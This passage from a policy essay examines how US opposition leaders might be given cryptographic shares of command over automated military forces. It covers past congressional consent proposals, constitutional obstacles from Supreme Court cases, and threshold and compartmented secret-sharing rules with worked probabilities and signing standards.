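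This was the fullest advance notice in these episodes, and it changed nothing that the public could see. Representatives Thomas Massie, a Republican, and Ro Khanna, a Democrat, had been planning to force a House vote the following week on restricting strikes against Iran, but the attack came first. The leaders who had known about it could not have warned the public without revealing classified plans.

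Fighting later stopped under a ceasefire and resumed on July 7. The president's letter informing congressional leaders is dated July 10, three days after the new strikes began, according to Jewish Insider's *Democrats denounce Trump's return to Iran war* (2026). Congress had passed a resolution in June to end the war, though its legal force is disputed. On July 13, Schumer responded publicly to the new strikes by calling the president's approach "a recipe for utter disaster".

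### A briefing about troops at home

In September 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy adviser, gave the Senate Armed Services Committee a classified briefing that Congress had required by law. The committee is larger than the Gang of Eight, and the briefing was supposed to cover the National Defense Strategy. But senators also asked whether the administration had discussed sending the National Guard to provide security on election day, which is much closer to the danger that giving the opposition a share of command authority is meant to address.

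Colby said he had heard of such discussions but was not leading on the issue. Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties voice criticism about Pentagon briefing*, an Associated Press report, describes complaints from Republicans as well as Democrats. Among the Republicans, Kevin Cramer said the session amounted to "dodge and punt" and Mike Rounds said the Pentagon still owed the committee its report, but Jim Banks said Colby had answered all his questions.

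General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had given a clearer answer the month before, when he wrote to Senator Elissa Slotkin that there were no plans to send federal troops or federalized National Guard members to polling places. That was useful to know, but the president could have made new plans. Even when the law requires an official to brief legislators, the official might not answer their questions.

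The administration then appears to have seen the Congress elected in the midterms, rather than the Gang of Eight, as a real constraint. The Times of Israel's *Trump advisers told him he has until new Congress* (2026) relays an NBC report that advisers had told the president that if he was going to restart major operations against Iran, he should do so before the new Congress took office in January. US officials expected the new Congress to hamper operations through investigations, budget cuts and legislation. They were not reported to have raised similar concerns about the four Gang of Eight seats that Democrats had held throughout the war. If the account is right, it also suggests that a president may hurry to act before a check takes effect, which could happen in the months before a command-share scheme came into force.

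### What would turn notice into a command share

Giving opposition leaders a share of command would require a wider scope than that of section 3093, which concerns operations abroad and separately forbids covert action intended to influence American politics. If a president sent automated forces to surround a state legislature, section 3093 would not require him to tell the Gang of Eight anything.

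The holder would also have to be told early enough to consider an order before signing it. The briefing in the week of the February strikes might have allowed that, but a call just before an attack leaves time for little more than a protest. When leaders only receive notice, a missed call like Rubio's leaves one person uninformed. If that person held an indispensable share, the missed call would stop the operation, unless the rules provided a substitute or treated silence as consent.

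Holders would need cleared staff who could advise them at short notice, including a lawyer and someone who understands the weapons. They would also need to read the order itself, including its targets, region and expiry date. Colby's session shows how little an oral briefing may convey, and a holder who signed after only a briefing might approve something quite different from what they had heard. Each additional adviser increases the risk of a leak, which worried Carter in 1980. A small permanent office for each holder would limit that risk better than bringing in new advisers for each operation.

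The holder's answer would also have to go on record. Under section 3093 the president must keep a list of which members of Congress received a finding and on what date, but he need not record whether they agreed. Rockefeller had to create his own evidence by writing a letter and keeping a copy. Without a record, an administration can later imply that the leaders it briefed went along, and a leader who did go along can claim to have objected. A cryptographic signature on a specific order would prove that the holder consented, though not what officials had told the holder beforehand. A refusal would need a separate record with reasons, because a missing signature looks the same whether the holder objected or never saw the request.

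None of this would amount to command authority unless the weapons also rejected any order that lacked the reserved share. The ban on funding covert action without a presidential finding is a partial precedent, since it requires a particular person's approval. But it relies on officials to withhold the money, and it protects the president's authority over his own agencies.

Baker's provision governs how to read the existing intelligence-reporting duties, so it would not by itself stop Congress from passing a separate statute that requires a leader's consent to certain military orders. It is harder to say whether the Constitution allows Congress to give its own leaders that power.

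## American proposals to require congressional leaders' consent, and the constitutional obstacles

Since the 1970s, Americans have drafted several plans to make presidents involve congressional leaders before using military force. The plans were meant for nuclear escalation and foreign wars, so none deals with automated forces. Each had to define whom the president must ask, about which acts, and what happens if they refuse. Among the main proposals, only Jeremy Stone's committee on nuclear first use would have given legislators a binding vote that the president's party could not win alone. It also raises the most serious constitutional problems.

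### Stone's committee on nuclear first use

During the Cold War, the United States planned to use nuclear weapons first if a Soviet conventional attack threatened to overrun Western Europe, and the president alone could give the order. Stone (1984), who directed the Federation of American Scientists, a campaigning group, argued in *Common Ground* that leaving this decision to the president alone was unnecessary and unlawful. He accepted that a president must be able to answer a nuclear attack at once, but argued that a conventional war would not be lost in minutes, so there would be time to ask a small committee of Congress.

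The Federation had drafted a suitable bill in 1975. It would require the president to get the consent of a majority of a special committee before using nuclear weapons in a conflict where nobody else had used them. The committee's fourteen members would be the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chairman and ranking member of each of five committees that dealt with the armed forces, foreign affairs and atomic energy. They could grant or refuse the president's request but could not propose a nuclear attack themselves.

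As in the Gang of Eight, the paired offices would have split the seats evenly between two parties, seven each. A majority is eight, so the president would have needed at least one vote from the other party even if all seven members of his own party agreed. Stone defended the committee as a check by Congress, but it would also have guaranteed the opposition a part in the decision. This guarantee was weaker than a reserved share because, if the president's own party supported him, the opposition could block him only if all seven of its members voted no.

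Before passing on an order, the secretary of defense or the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have asked the secretary of state to confirm that the committee had approved it. Stone called this in effect a two-key system. But the president appoints the secretary of state, and a secretary willing to lie could have confirmed an approval the committee never gave. If the weapons themselves verified the members' signatures, the safeguard would not depend on the secretary's honesty.

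Stone left several acts to the president alone, including retaliation for a nuclear attack, a response to incoming missiles, and a strike to prevent an imminent nuclear attack on the United States. Congress could also suspend the rule when it declared war. Stone saw that a president might misuse the exception for imminent attacks by claiming that the Soviet Union was about to use nuclear weapons in Europe. A rule for automated forces would be open to the same misuse if it exempted emergencies and let the president decide what counted as one.

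Nobody introduced the 1975 bill. Senator J. William Fulbright had already proposed a simpler rule that would have required the whole Congress to authorize nuclear first use unless it had declared war, but the Senate rejected it by 68 votes to 10. When Stone revived the committee plan in 1984, the Defense Department's general counsel replied that the extra procedure would probably weaken deterrence. A Senate committee took up the president's nuclear authority again in November 2017 but could not agree on what to do, according to *Nuclear Weapons, the War Powers, and the Constitution*. The president still has sole authority, as The Republic of Agora (2025) reports, although majorities of the public want Congress and military leaders to have a greater role.

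### Groups that could only advise

Later proposals guaranteed opposition leaders a seat in consultations but gave them nothing to vote on. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires presidents to consult Congress before sending troops into hostilities, and to withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress has approved. Presidents of both parties have called it unconstitutional. In the late 1980s, Ronald Reagan's administration sent warships to protect Kuwaiti tankers during the Iran-Iraq War and would not admit that the warships had entered hostilities.

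Representative Howard Berman and several colleagues responded in 1988 with a House bill, H.J. Res. 675. Berman recalled in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *The Role for Congress and the President in War* (2009) that the bill would have required the president to consult a permanent group of congressional leaders and some members chosen by each party's caucus. Letting each party choose some members would have guaranteed the opposition a place under unified government, but the president could have acted without the group's agreement. A Senate bill of the same year, a copy of which is in the CIA's *New War Powers Act* (1988), would have sped up votes on legislation to withdraw forces from hostilities. Neither bill became law.

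The National War Powers Commission, led by two former secretaries of state, the Republican James Baker and the Democrat Warren Christopher, revived the idea in 2008. Its twelve members, half from each party, unanimously proposed replacing the 1973 resolution with a War Powers Consultation Act, which would create a joint committee of House and Senate leaders and the chairmen and ranking members of important committees (KPBS 2008). The joint committee would have a permanent staff and access to intelligence, which members of the Gang of Eight have complained of lacking.

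Christopher told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that the president would consult the joint committee before any combat operation expected to last more than a week, or within three days of its start if secrecy made earlier consultation impossible. Both chambers would vote within 30 days on whether to approve the operation. If they did not approve it, any member could propose a resolution of disapproval, but the president could veto it, and overriding the veto would take two thirds of each chamber. If every senator voted, a president with the support of 34 could continue the war.

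Louis Fisher, a war powers specialist at the Library of Congress, concluded in *The Baker-Christopher War Powers Commission* that the plan strengthened the president's capacity to start wars and weakened congressional control. His criticism seems fair on the main point, because the 1973 resolution requires, at least on paper, that a war stop if Congress does nothing, and the commission's bill would have let it continue. In return, the commissioners hoped for a law that presidents would actually obey. Senators John McCain and Tim Kaine introduced a version in 2014, but Congress did not pass it.

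The commission's plan would have done very little to stop a one-party seizure of power. Troops could surround a legislature and arrest its leaders in a day, well short of the plan's one-week threshold for consultation. The commission also took no side on whether Congress or the president controls the decision to fight, and its bill expressly preserved both branches' claims. It could avoid that dispute because its joint committee had no power to block military action.

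### The next two people in line

In *How to limit presidential authority to order the use of nuclear weapons*, Gronlund, Wright and Fetter (2018) set out how the next two people in the line of succession, normally the vice president and the Speaker of the House, could hold a veto over nuclear orders. The president would choose the attack, and the Pentagon's command centre would confirm that both officials agreed before carrying it out. The rule would cover retaliation as well as first use. Each official would judge whether the president was fit to give the order and whether the attack complied with the law of war.

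The plan uses existing equipment, with which the Federal Emergency Management Agency tracks everyone in the line of succession so that officials can reach a new president quickly. If the command centre could not reach the others in time, the president could act with one of them, or alone.

Gronlund and colleagues chose elected officials mainly because the president cannot dismiss them. They contrast this with a plan by Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, under which the secretary of defense would certify that an order for first use came from the president and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. If either refused, the president could dismiss that official, and then any replacements, until someone agreed.

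The opposition gets a veto under the succession plan only if it controls the House, which it did not at the start of 2026. Adding the third in line, the president pro tempore of the Senate, would not have given it a veto either, because that person also comes from the majority party by custom. The Betts-Waxman plan gives the opposition no role.

No president has adopted the succession plan. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2019) restated it. In *Presidents Do Have Limits on Nuclear Use But Need More*, Gronlund and Wright later asked Joe Biden to require additional consent on his own authority and so set a standard for his successors. This would not require a law, but the next president could cancel the arrangement.

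### Why a member of Congress probably cannot hold a share

A statute that gave a share of military command to the House minority leader, for example, would face a constitutional obstacle whether consenting to a military order is a legislative or an executive act. One member cannot perform a legislative act on behalf of Congress, and no member of Congress can perform an executive act.

The legislative half of the dilemma comes from *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired, and the attorney general decided not to deport him. An immigration law let either chamber of Congress reverse such decisions, and the House reversed this one. The Supreme Court struck down this "legislative veto", holding that when Congress changes people's legal rights or duties, both chambers must pass a measure and present it to the president to sign or veto.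 A single leader who withholds a signature meets neither requirement.

Stone published his plan a year after *Chadha*, and in November 1985 the Federation of American Scientists invited constitutional lawyers to debate whether it was constitutional under that ruling. *Lawyers Debate Congressional Limits on First Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1986) records their arguments. William Banks, a law professor, argued that Stone's committee would not exercise a legislative veto. In *Chadha*, Congress had given the attorney general a power and kept the right to cancel his use of it. Stone's bill would give the president no power to use nuclear weapons first, and the committee could only lift the ban when he asked. Banks thought this also preserved the president's right to sign or veto, because the committee could not act without his request and he could still decide not to use the weapons. He admitted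 that it was much harder to explain how fourteen members could act for two chambers.

Stephen Carter, of Yale, thought that problem was probably fatal. He believed that Congress could forbid nuclear first use, and that both chambers together could even order troops home without the president's signature. But fourteen legislators, he argued, however distinguished, "are not the Congress of the United States". If Congress had too little time to meet, he doubted that the committee would have enough either.

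Charles Tiefer, a lawyer for the House, replied that *Chadha* was about domestic law, where Congress gives officials limited powers and courts check that they stay within them. He argued that foreign affairs and war were different because Congress cannot write detailed rules in advance and judges rarely intervene. He also argued that the leaders were the natural people to speak for Congress when the whole body could not meet. But he accepted that a similar committee would be unconstitutional "in purely domestic affairs". This concession matters for command shares because the orders most likely to be part of one party's seizure of power would send forces against Americans at home. Tiefer's argument would help an opposition leader block a strike on a foreign country, but probably not a deployment around the Capitol.

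The executive half of the dilemma comes from *Bowsher v. Synar*, which the Supreme Court decided a few months after the Federation published the debate. A 1985 law required automatic spending cuts if the deficit was too large, and it had the comptroller general, who heads Congress's audit office, determine the cuts the president had to make. The Court held that determining the cuts was executive work because it meant carrying out a law, and that Congress could not give such work to an official it could remove. A minority leader is even closer to Congress than the comptroller general was, because the leader is a member of Congress and party colleagues can replace him or her at any time.

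The Supreme Court case closest to a share of military command is *Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority v. Citizens for the Abatement of Aircraft Noise* (1991). Congress had agreed to hand over the two federal airports near Washington to a regional authority, but it wanted to keep influence over National Airport, which members used for flights home. So it required the authority to set up a review board of nine members of Congress who could veto its major decisions, such as its budget and airport plans. The law described the board members as serving in their individual capacities, as representatives of airport users.

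The Court struck the board down without needing to decide whether its veto was legislative or executive. If the veto was legislative, the board had bypassed the two chambers and the president, and if it was executive, an agent of Congress could not exercise it. The board was invalid even though its members were supposed to act as individuals and could only block decisions made by others. A defender of command shares therefore cannot rely on the argument that an opposition leader would only block orders, not issue them.

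The airports decision would also be a problem for the succession plan. Gronlund and colleagues argue that the Speaker has a legitimate claim to take part because the law already makes the Speaker a possible commander in chief. But the succession statute requires a Speaker to resign from Congress before acting as president, whereas the plan would let the Speaker veto orders while still leading the House. The vice president's share is much less open to this objection, since the vice president belongs to the executive.

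The courts might never rule on these constitutional questions. Tiefer pointed out that the Supreme Court had avoided deciding whether the Vietnam War was legal, and Christopher told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that judges had turned away war-powers suits by as many as 100 members of Congress. But congressional leaders could lose their share of authority even without a ruling against it. John Norton Moore, a law professor who opposed Stone's plan, warned that a president might ignore a committee's refusal, declare the law unconstitutional and use nuclear weapons, which would start an impeachment crisis in the middle of a nuclear war. A split key would prevent the president from firing immediately, but he could cite his legal opinion when telling engineers to install a new key.

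Stone's bill partly addressed this by requiring the president to report to the committee every year, so that if a president refused, someone might be able to sue in peacetime. A command-share statute could require regular test signatures for the same reason. It would be much better to discover during an exercise than in a crisis that the president considered the law void.

### Choosing a holder from outside Congress

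Even if the holder were not a legislator but, perhaps, a retired general or judge, *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) would prevent opposition leaders from making the appointment themselves. Congress had created the Federal Election Commission with six voting members, two chosen by the president and four by congressional leaders. The Supreme Court held that anyone who exercises significant authority under federal law is an officer of the United States. The president must nominate such officers and the Senate must confirm them, although Congress can let the president alone, the courts or the heads of departments appoint less senior ones. Approving military orders would surely count as significant authority.

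An opposition leader also could not accept a presidential appointment and stay in Congress. Article I of the Constitution bars anyone from serving in either chamber while holding an office under the United States. The same clause bars members from appointment to an office that Congress created during the term for which they were elected, even if they resign first. A senator who had just won a six-year term when Congress created the post might have to wait nearly six years to take it.

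Presidents have not always observed the first rule strictly. Members of Congress have held commissions in the military reserves, and in 1974 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to this practice because the plaintiffs lacked standing. A court might also decline to hear a challenge to an opposition leader's appointment, but that possibility is a weak basis for a safeguard whose main opponent would be the president.

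### Forces that Congress has paid for

All these cases concern who may hold a share of command. Presidents would also object to sharing it at all, because the Constitution makes the president commander in chief. Moore raised this objection at the Federation's conference. He was unsure whether Congress could ban nuclear first use altogether, but he was sure that a committee deciding on a particular attack would be part of the chain of command. He asked whether Congress could likewise set up a committee to decide which hill the army should attack. Robert Turner, a former State Department official, added that the framers had seen the Continental Congress try to manage a war and did not want to repeat the experience.

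The usual reply is that the president commands only the forces that Congress creates. Allan Ides, a law professor, asked Moore whether Congress could refuse to buy a new missile and, if so, whether it could buy the missile but order the armed forces to keep it in storage until Congress decided otherwise. Carter agreed that Congress could define what its forces were allowed to do. He saw no difficulty with a law that forbade first use unless certain conditions were met, or one that moved tactical nuclear weapons back from the border in Germany. In 1973 Congress had cut off money for fighting in and around Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia.

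Turner answered the broadest version of this argument well. Congress also funds the Supreme Court, but it could not require the justices to uphold certain laws in return, so paying for something does not entitle Congress to attach every possible condition. Still, nobody at the conference convincingly explained why a rule on using one type of weapon would be as extreme. Paul Warnke, a former arms-control official, observed that a treaty could ban nuclear first use and asked why an ordinary law could not.

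American presidents have also accepted that they need someone else's agreement to use some of their weapons. Alton Frye, of the Council on Foreign Relations, told the conference that for thirty years British prime ministers had been assured that the United States would not launch nuclear weapons from Britain on its own. American cruise missiles there could not leave their bases without a Royal Air Force unit. A foreign government thus had more control over some American weapons than the opposition in Congress did. But presidents had agreed to this themselves, so it does not prove that Congress could force a similar arrangement on them.

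For automated forces, the commander-in-chief objection is strongest against a share of command that could prevent the president from repelling an invasion. It is much weaker against a share that covers only domestic operations, because the Constitution lets Congress decide when the government may call out the militia to enforce the law or suppress an insurrection. Congress therefore has the best claim to require consent for domestic orders, but Tiefer's defence of letting its own leaders give that consent fails for such orders. A share held by someone outside Congress would fit the constitutional rules better.

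### Ways round the obstacles

Congress could address the commander-in-chief objection most directly by setting conditions on weapons purchases. It could fund automated weapons only if their hardware rejected certain orders that lacked a designated holder's signature. The president would then command a force that had never been able to carry out those orders without the signature, and Congress could write the requirement into the contracts years before any crisis. But this would not make a legislator an acceptable holder. The Supreme Court struck down the airports board even though it was a condition on a transfer of federal property.

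Giving the consent power to people who are not legislators avoids the bar on serving in Congress and the executive at once. It also avoids most of the difficulty from *Chadha* and *Bowsher*, provided that Congress does not control those people. For nuclear first use, FPRI's *Unchecked and Unbalanced* (2019) recommends requiring the consent of the secretary of defense and the attorney general, partly because a stronger role for Congress would raise constitutional problems. These two officials are probably the easiest choice to defend in court, but both belong to the president's administration.

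To satisfy *Buckley*, Fontana proposes that the opposition party draw up a list of names from which the president must appoint someone. The president would formally make the appointment but could not give the post to one of his own supporters. *Bowsher* offers some precedent, since the president chose the comptroller general from names recommended by congressional leaders, and the Court objected only to Congress's power to remove that officer. But those recommendations did not bind the president. A binding list of one name would leave him no choice, and a court might well object to a binding list of three.

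The source of the list would also matter. After losing the airports case, Congress changed the review board so that its members no longer had to be legislators but still came from lists supplied by congressional leaders. In 1994 a federal appeals court struck down the new board too, because it was still an agent of Congress. A list from the opposition party's national committee might avoid that problem, but it would give a private organization a formal role in choosing a military official, which would bring its own legal challenges.

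A milder rule could be modeled on the Federal Election Commission. After *Buckley*, Congress let the president nominate all six members, but no more than three could belong to one party and most important decisions needed four votes, so neither party can make those decisions alone. The president still chooses which members of the other party to nominate, though by custom he has usually taken the advice of its leaders in the Senate. A six-member board sharing military command could work the same way, but in a crisis the president would abandon this custom before any of the legal requirements.

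The president might still be able to dismiss any holder he appoints. In February 2025 Donald Trump told Ellen Weintraub, a Democratic member of the election commission, that he was removing her. Congress could try to forbid dismissal without good cause, but in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) the Supreme Court struck down such protection for the sole director of a consumer-finance agency. Judges would probably be even less willing to protect someone who could block military orders. A better defence might be to bar temporary replacements by law and have the weapons still require the reserved share while the post is empty, so that a president who dismissed the holder would still be unable to give the order.

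Congress could avoid the question of who holds a share of command authority by requiring a new law before each use of automated forces in a defined class of domestic operations. Both chambers would vote and the president would sign, as *Chadha* requires. But if the president's party controlled both chambers, it could pass the law without the opposition, at least if the Senate limited debate to prevent a filibuster. Stone suggested using each chamber's internal rules, which courts do not normally review, to make a committee's decision equivalent to action by Congress. The chambers could similarly adopt a rule that no such bill may reach the floor without the minority leader's consent, but a majority can usually change its own chamber's rules.

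Only a constitutional amendment could remove all these obstacles at once. It could let a sitting minority leader share command authority, say how that person takes office, protect them from dismissal and limit the commander-in-chief power. Some foreign constitutions already let a small parliamentary committee act for the whole legislature in an emergency. An American amendment would normally need a two-thirds vote in both chambers of Congress and ratification by 38 states, so in practice both major parties would have to support it. They are most likely to do so when neither expects to hold the presidency for long, because each would then give up some control of the armed forces in return for protection it expected to need soon.

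## Writing party shares into a threshold rule

Once a state has settled who may lawfully hold command shares, it must decide how many holders have to agree to an order. Shares reserved for the opposition protect against one party seizing power only if the governing party's holders cannot reach that number by themselves. But the opposition's holders can then also block an order the country needs. No threshold gives the protection without this risk, though the state can choose which kinds of order the threshold applies to.

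### When the governing party needs the opposition

Suppose there are n command shares, the opposition holds b of them, and any t shares are enough to authorize an order. The governing party holds the remaining n − b shares, so it cannot act alone exactly when

t > n − b.

If all the opposition's holders refuse to sign, only the governing party's n − b shares remain, and they are too few exactly when t > n − b. The condition is the same because in both cases the governing party is trying to issue an order with only its own shares. The arithmetic does not depend on whether the opposition is refusing a coup or a legitimate operation.

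The result also holds for rules that do more than count shares. A state could choose any access structure, which is a list of the combinations of holders who can authorize an order. If no combination consists entirely of the governing party's holders, that party cannot act alone, but the opposition can block an order by refusing together. Better cryptography therefore cannot stop the governing party from issuing an order alone without also letting the opposition block that order. Time limits and rules about silence can change the effect of a refusal, but they weaken both the protection and the opposition's power to obstruct.

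A state can still choose how many opposition holders it takes to approve an order or block one. If the whole governing party agrees, an order needs r = t − (n − b) opposition signatures, and b − r + 1 refusals block it. With two opposition holders, one of these numbers is always 1, so a single leader can either let an order through or stop it. With three, the state could set both numbers at 2. No single opposition leader could then enable a seizure or obstruct a legitimate order, though one more person would know about every secret operation.

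### Six holders under unified government

Under unified government in the United States, a rule could give one share each to the president, the defence secretary, and the majority and minority leaders of both chambers. The governing party would hold four shares and the opposition two, so n is 6 and b is 2. This example leaves aside the legal obstacles to giving members of Congress a share.

A 4-of-6 rule gives no protection against a united governing party, because the party's four holders can authorize any order even if both minority leaders refuse. The rule does help if the party splits, since a majority leader who refused to sign would leave the president needing a signature from the opposition. But the president can dismiss a defence secretary who refuses, and a majority leader who breaks with the president may soon lose the post.

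A 5-of-6 rule does give protection, because the governing party is one share short and needs at least one minority leader to sign. The two minority leaders can block any order by refusing together, but one alone cannot block an order that everyone else supports.

This holds whichever party controls each chamber. The paired offices split evenly in a two-party Congress, as they do in the Gang of Eight, so the president's party always has four of the six shares.

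The main drawback of the 5-of-6 rule is that the president's vote counts the same as everyone else's. The defence secretary and the four congressional leaders could send forces into action over the president's objection. Because those five include members of both parties, one party would be unlikely to seize power this way, but overriding the president would be hard to reconcile with having a commander in chief.

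### Compartments

A compartmented rule would keep the president indispensable. It divides the holders into groups and requires a certain number of signatures from each group. Extra signatures from one group cannot make up for missing signatures from another. In the six-holder example, an order could require:

- the president,
- at least two of the other three governing-party holders, and
- at least one of the two opposition holders.

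Simmons (1990) described this kind of scheme in *How to (Really) Share a Secret* while working at Sandia National Laboratories, which develops American nuclear weapons. His example was a treaty that required two members each from a Russian and an American team to agree before anyone could take a controlled action. No number of Russians could replace a missing American. Simmons later wrote, in *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*, of parties to such a scheme "none of whom can substitute for any of the others".

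He distinguished this from a multilevel scheme, in which people of different rank can replace one another. If two colonels or three majors can launch a missile, a colonel and two majors should be able to launch it too. This makes sense inside an army, where everyone is supposed to want the same thing and an extra major makes up for the lower rank. It would be a mistake for a reserved share, because the governing party could replace the opposition's signature with several of its own.

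To build a compartmented scheme, a dealer can split the key twice. As *Crucial and Redundant Shares and Compartments in Secret Sharing* (2019) describes, each compartment receives one share of the key, and that share becomes a new secret to divide among its members. Suppose again that the key is 7, and that it is the sum of three numbers, 2, 4 and 1. The president receives the 2. The dealer hides the 4 on a straight line, so that any two of the other governing-party holders can recover it, and gives the 1 to both minority leaders. Everyone in the governing party together can recover 2 and 4, but not the 1. (Real schemes use arithmetic in which knowing two of the three numbers reveals nothing about the key.)

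Brickell (1990), in *Some Ideal Secret Sharing Schemes*, showed how to build compartmented schemes in which each person's share comes from the same range of values as the key, so this more complicated kind of rule does not require anyone to keep a larger secret.

Engineers sometimes design secret-sharing systems to work even if a few people enter the wrong number, but this safety feature could defeat the rule. Simmons pointed out that if a system needs k shares and tolerates s wrong ones, k − s people can enter their real shares and make up the rest. A 5-of-6 system that tolerated one mistake in this way would let the governing party's four holders enter a random number in place of an opposition share. To prevent this, the system would have to require extra correct shares, which would make orders harder to authorize.

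The compartments also have to be defined by party, not by office title. Suppose the president's party controls the Senate but not the House, and the third compartment belongs to "the minority leaders". The president could then get two signatures from the defence secretary and the Senate majority leader, and one from the House minority leader, so all the signatures would come from the president's party. The 5-of-6 rule avoids this problem because the president's party holds four shares whichever chambers it controls.

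### How often an order would succeed

Suppose each of the six holders is reachable and willing to sign with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance of getting at least four signatures is 0.984, and the chance of getting at least five is 0.886. The compartmented rule requires signatures from the president (probability 0.9), at least two of the other three governing-party holders (0.972), and at least one opposition holder (0.99), so the chance of meeting it is the product, 0.866.

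Most failures under the compartmented rule are unrelated to the opposition. Without the third requirement, the chance of success would be 0.875, so on these assumptions the reserved share lowers the chance of success by less than one percentage point. Requiring the president personally lowers it much more, because the president has no substitute.

But the two opposition leaders are unlikely to decide independently, because they belong to the same party, hear from the same colleagues and may have similar suspicions of the president. If they always made the same decision, the compartmented rule would succeed with probability 0.787 and the 5-of-6 rule with probability 0.853. In *Do Not Trust in Numbers* (2022), Alpos and Cachin criticise distributed cryptography for the same simplification, because designers state their assumptions only as numbers of participants and treat all participants as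 identical.

Using 0.9 for everyone also doesn't fit a seizure of power, when some holders would be far more willing than others. Suppose each governing-party holder would support an unlawful order with probability 0.9 and each opposition holder with probability 0.05, again independently. The order would then succeed with probability 0.685 under the 4-of-6 rule, 0.065 under the 5-of-6 rule and 0.085 under the compartmented rule. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how much the last two rules protect against unlawful orders in return for their lower reliability.

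The 5-of-6 rule approves more good orders and fewer bad ones than the compartmented rule does. It blocks more bad orders because a dissenting majority leader and one minority leader can stop an order together, whereas under the compartmented rule the president could proceed even if both refused. A state would therefore choose the compartmented rule to preserve the president's role, and would give up a little protection to do so. Under both rules, a president with a united party would need to win over only one of the two opposition leaders, perhaps with a bribe.

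### A low power index and a joint veto

The Shapley-Shubik index, a standard measure of voting power, can make the compartmented rule look much worse for the opposition than it is. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced the index in 1954, and LibreTexts' *Calculating Power* explains that it measures how likely a voter is to be pivotal. If the holders of command shares sign an order one after another, the pivotal holder is the one whose signature makes the order valid. A holder's index is the fraction of all possible signing sequences in which that holder is pivotal.

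A lecture from the University of Kansas gives an example in which three voters have 7, 5 and 4 votes and a proposal needs 11 to pass. The voters can be ordered in six ways. The largest voter is pivotal in four of these orders and the others in one each, so their indices are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Yet the two smaller voters can block any proposal together, because the largest voter's 7 votes are not enough to pass it.

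Six holders can sign in 720 sequences. Under the compartmented rule, the president is pivotal in 312 of them (an index of 0.433), each of the other governing-party holders in 96 (0.133) and each opposition holder in 60 (0.083).

Each opposition holder scores so low because the other is a perfect substitute. A minority leader is pivotal only when signing after the president and at least two other governing-party holders but before the other minority leader, and most signing orders do not meet this condition. The score correctly reflects the weakness of a single minority leader, but the index does not measure what the two can do by refusing together.

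Macmillan's *The Shapley–Shubik Model* explains that the model leaves out political alliances to focus on the voting system. If the two minority leaders always act together, it makes more sense to treat them as one player. Their joint index is then 0.35, the same as the president's. This matches the rule, under which neither the president nor the opposition can act without the other.

The index does not show whether a rule protects against one-party seizure. The governing party can act alone under the 4-of-6 rule but not under the 5-of-6 rule, yet each holder has an index of 1/6 under both because all holders are interchangeable.

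The elected members of the UN Security Council also have low power indices but a joint veto. Hawkes Learning's *Weighted Voting Systems* explains that a resolution needs the votes of nine of the fifteen members, including all five permanent members. According to Gonit Sora's popular mathematics article *Is it me, or is "Veto" starting to sound really good*, the permanent members hold 98.14 percent of the voting power. The ten elected members share less than 2 percent, but any seven of them can block a resolution because only eight other votes remain.

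### Signing with current standards

Cryptographers have published detailed specifications for threshold signing, but standards for it are still incomplete. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies a widely known method in which the signers communicate in two rounds. The document is informational, not a formal internet standard.

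The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invites researchers to submit designs for public analysis, which may lead to later recommendations. By October 2026, NIST had listed 60 entries from three rounds of previews but had not set deadlines for full submissions. Its work covers only information unrelated to national security, so the armed forces would need their own approval for any scheme.

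The call allows for party shares. Brandão and Peralta accept designs with access structures other than a simple threshold, as long as adding people to an authorized group never makes it unauthorized. The compartmented rule meets this condition.

They also allow a design to sacrifice availability to prevent forgery, so a dishonest participant may be able to interrupt the signing. For command shares, this could give one person more blocking power than the rule intends. If the rule requires both minority leaders to refuse before an order is blocked, one of them might still block it alone by agreeing to take part and then sending a false partial result. The other holders would need a way to identify the culprit and start again without that person.

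A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge the kind of signature that FROST produces, which is also a concern for weapons that may stay in service for decades. NIST has standardized a signature method, ML-DSA, that should resist such attacks. In *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA*, Celi, del Pino and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first threshold scheme fully compatible with it. Their scheme supports up to six signers, enough for the six-holder example. Another team, in an abstract posted by the cryptographers' association IACR (2025), claims compatibility for any number of signers.

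A weapon could enforce a compartmented rule without a special scheme by checking three separate signatures: one from the president, a 2-of-3 threshold signature from the other governing-party holders, and one from either minority leader. Giving the two minority leaders separate keys would also create a better record by showing which of them had consented. A threshold signature normally looks like an ordinary signature and does not show who took part.

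### Different rules for different orders

Party leaders who can block an improper order of a given kind can also obstruct a proper one, so a state has to decide for each kind whether it fears misuse or obstruction more. It could give every weapon several public keys, one for each class of order, and divide each private key according to its own rule. Simmons considered a similar problem for a missile battery whose missiles have different launch codes. He wanted officers to use the same shares for any of the codes, because people could not remember several long numbers. A secure device can now store the shares, so holders could have a different one for each class.

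The table gives one possible set of rules for the six holders. "Governing-party holders" means the president, the defence secretary and the two majority leaders.

| Class of order | Who must sign | What the opposition can do | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| External defence | The president and one governing-party holder | Learn of the order afterwards | Delay could be disastrous |
| Attack abroad | The president and two governing-party holders | Read the order beforehand and object | There is usually more time, but the elected government decides whether to fight |
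| Domestic deployment | The president, two governing-party holders and one opposition holder | Block it by refusing together | This is the most direct route to a one-party seizure |
| Shutdown of forces at home | Both opposition holders, or the president and one governing-party holder | Stop the forces themselves | A mistaken halt is usually easier to repair than a mistaken use of force |
| Software updates | The same people as for domestic deployment | Block them by refusing together | An update could remove the signature check |
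| Replacing key holders | The president, two governing-party holders and both opposition holders | Block it by either one refusing | New holders could authorize any order |

Some of these choices are debatable. A state worried that a president might start a war to cancel an election might also require an opposition signature for attacks abroad. Stone's committee on nuclear first use was an attempt to share one especially dangerous decision of this kind.

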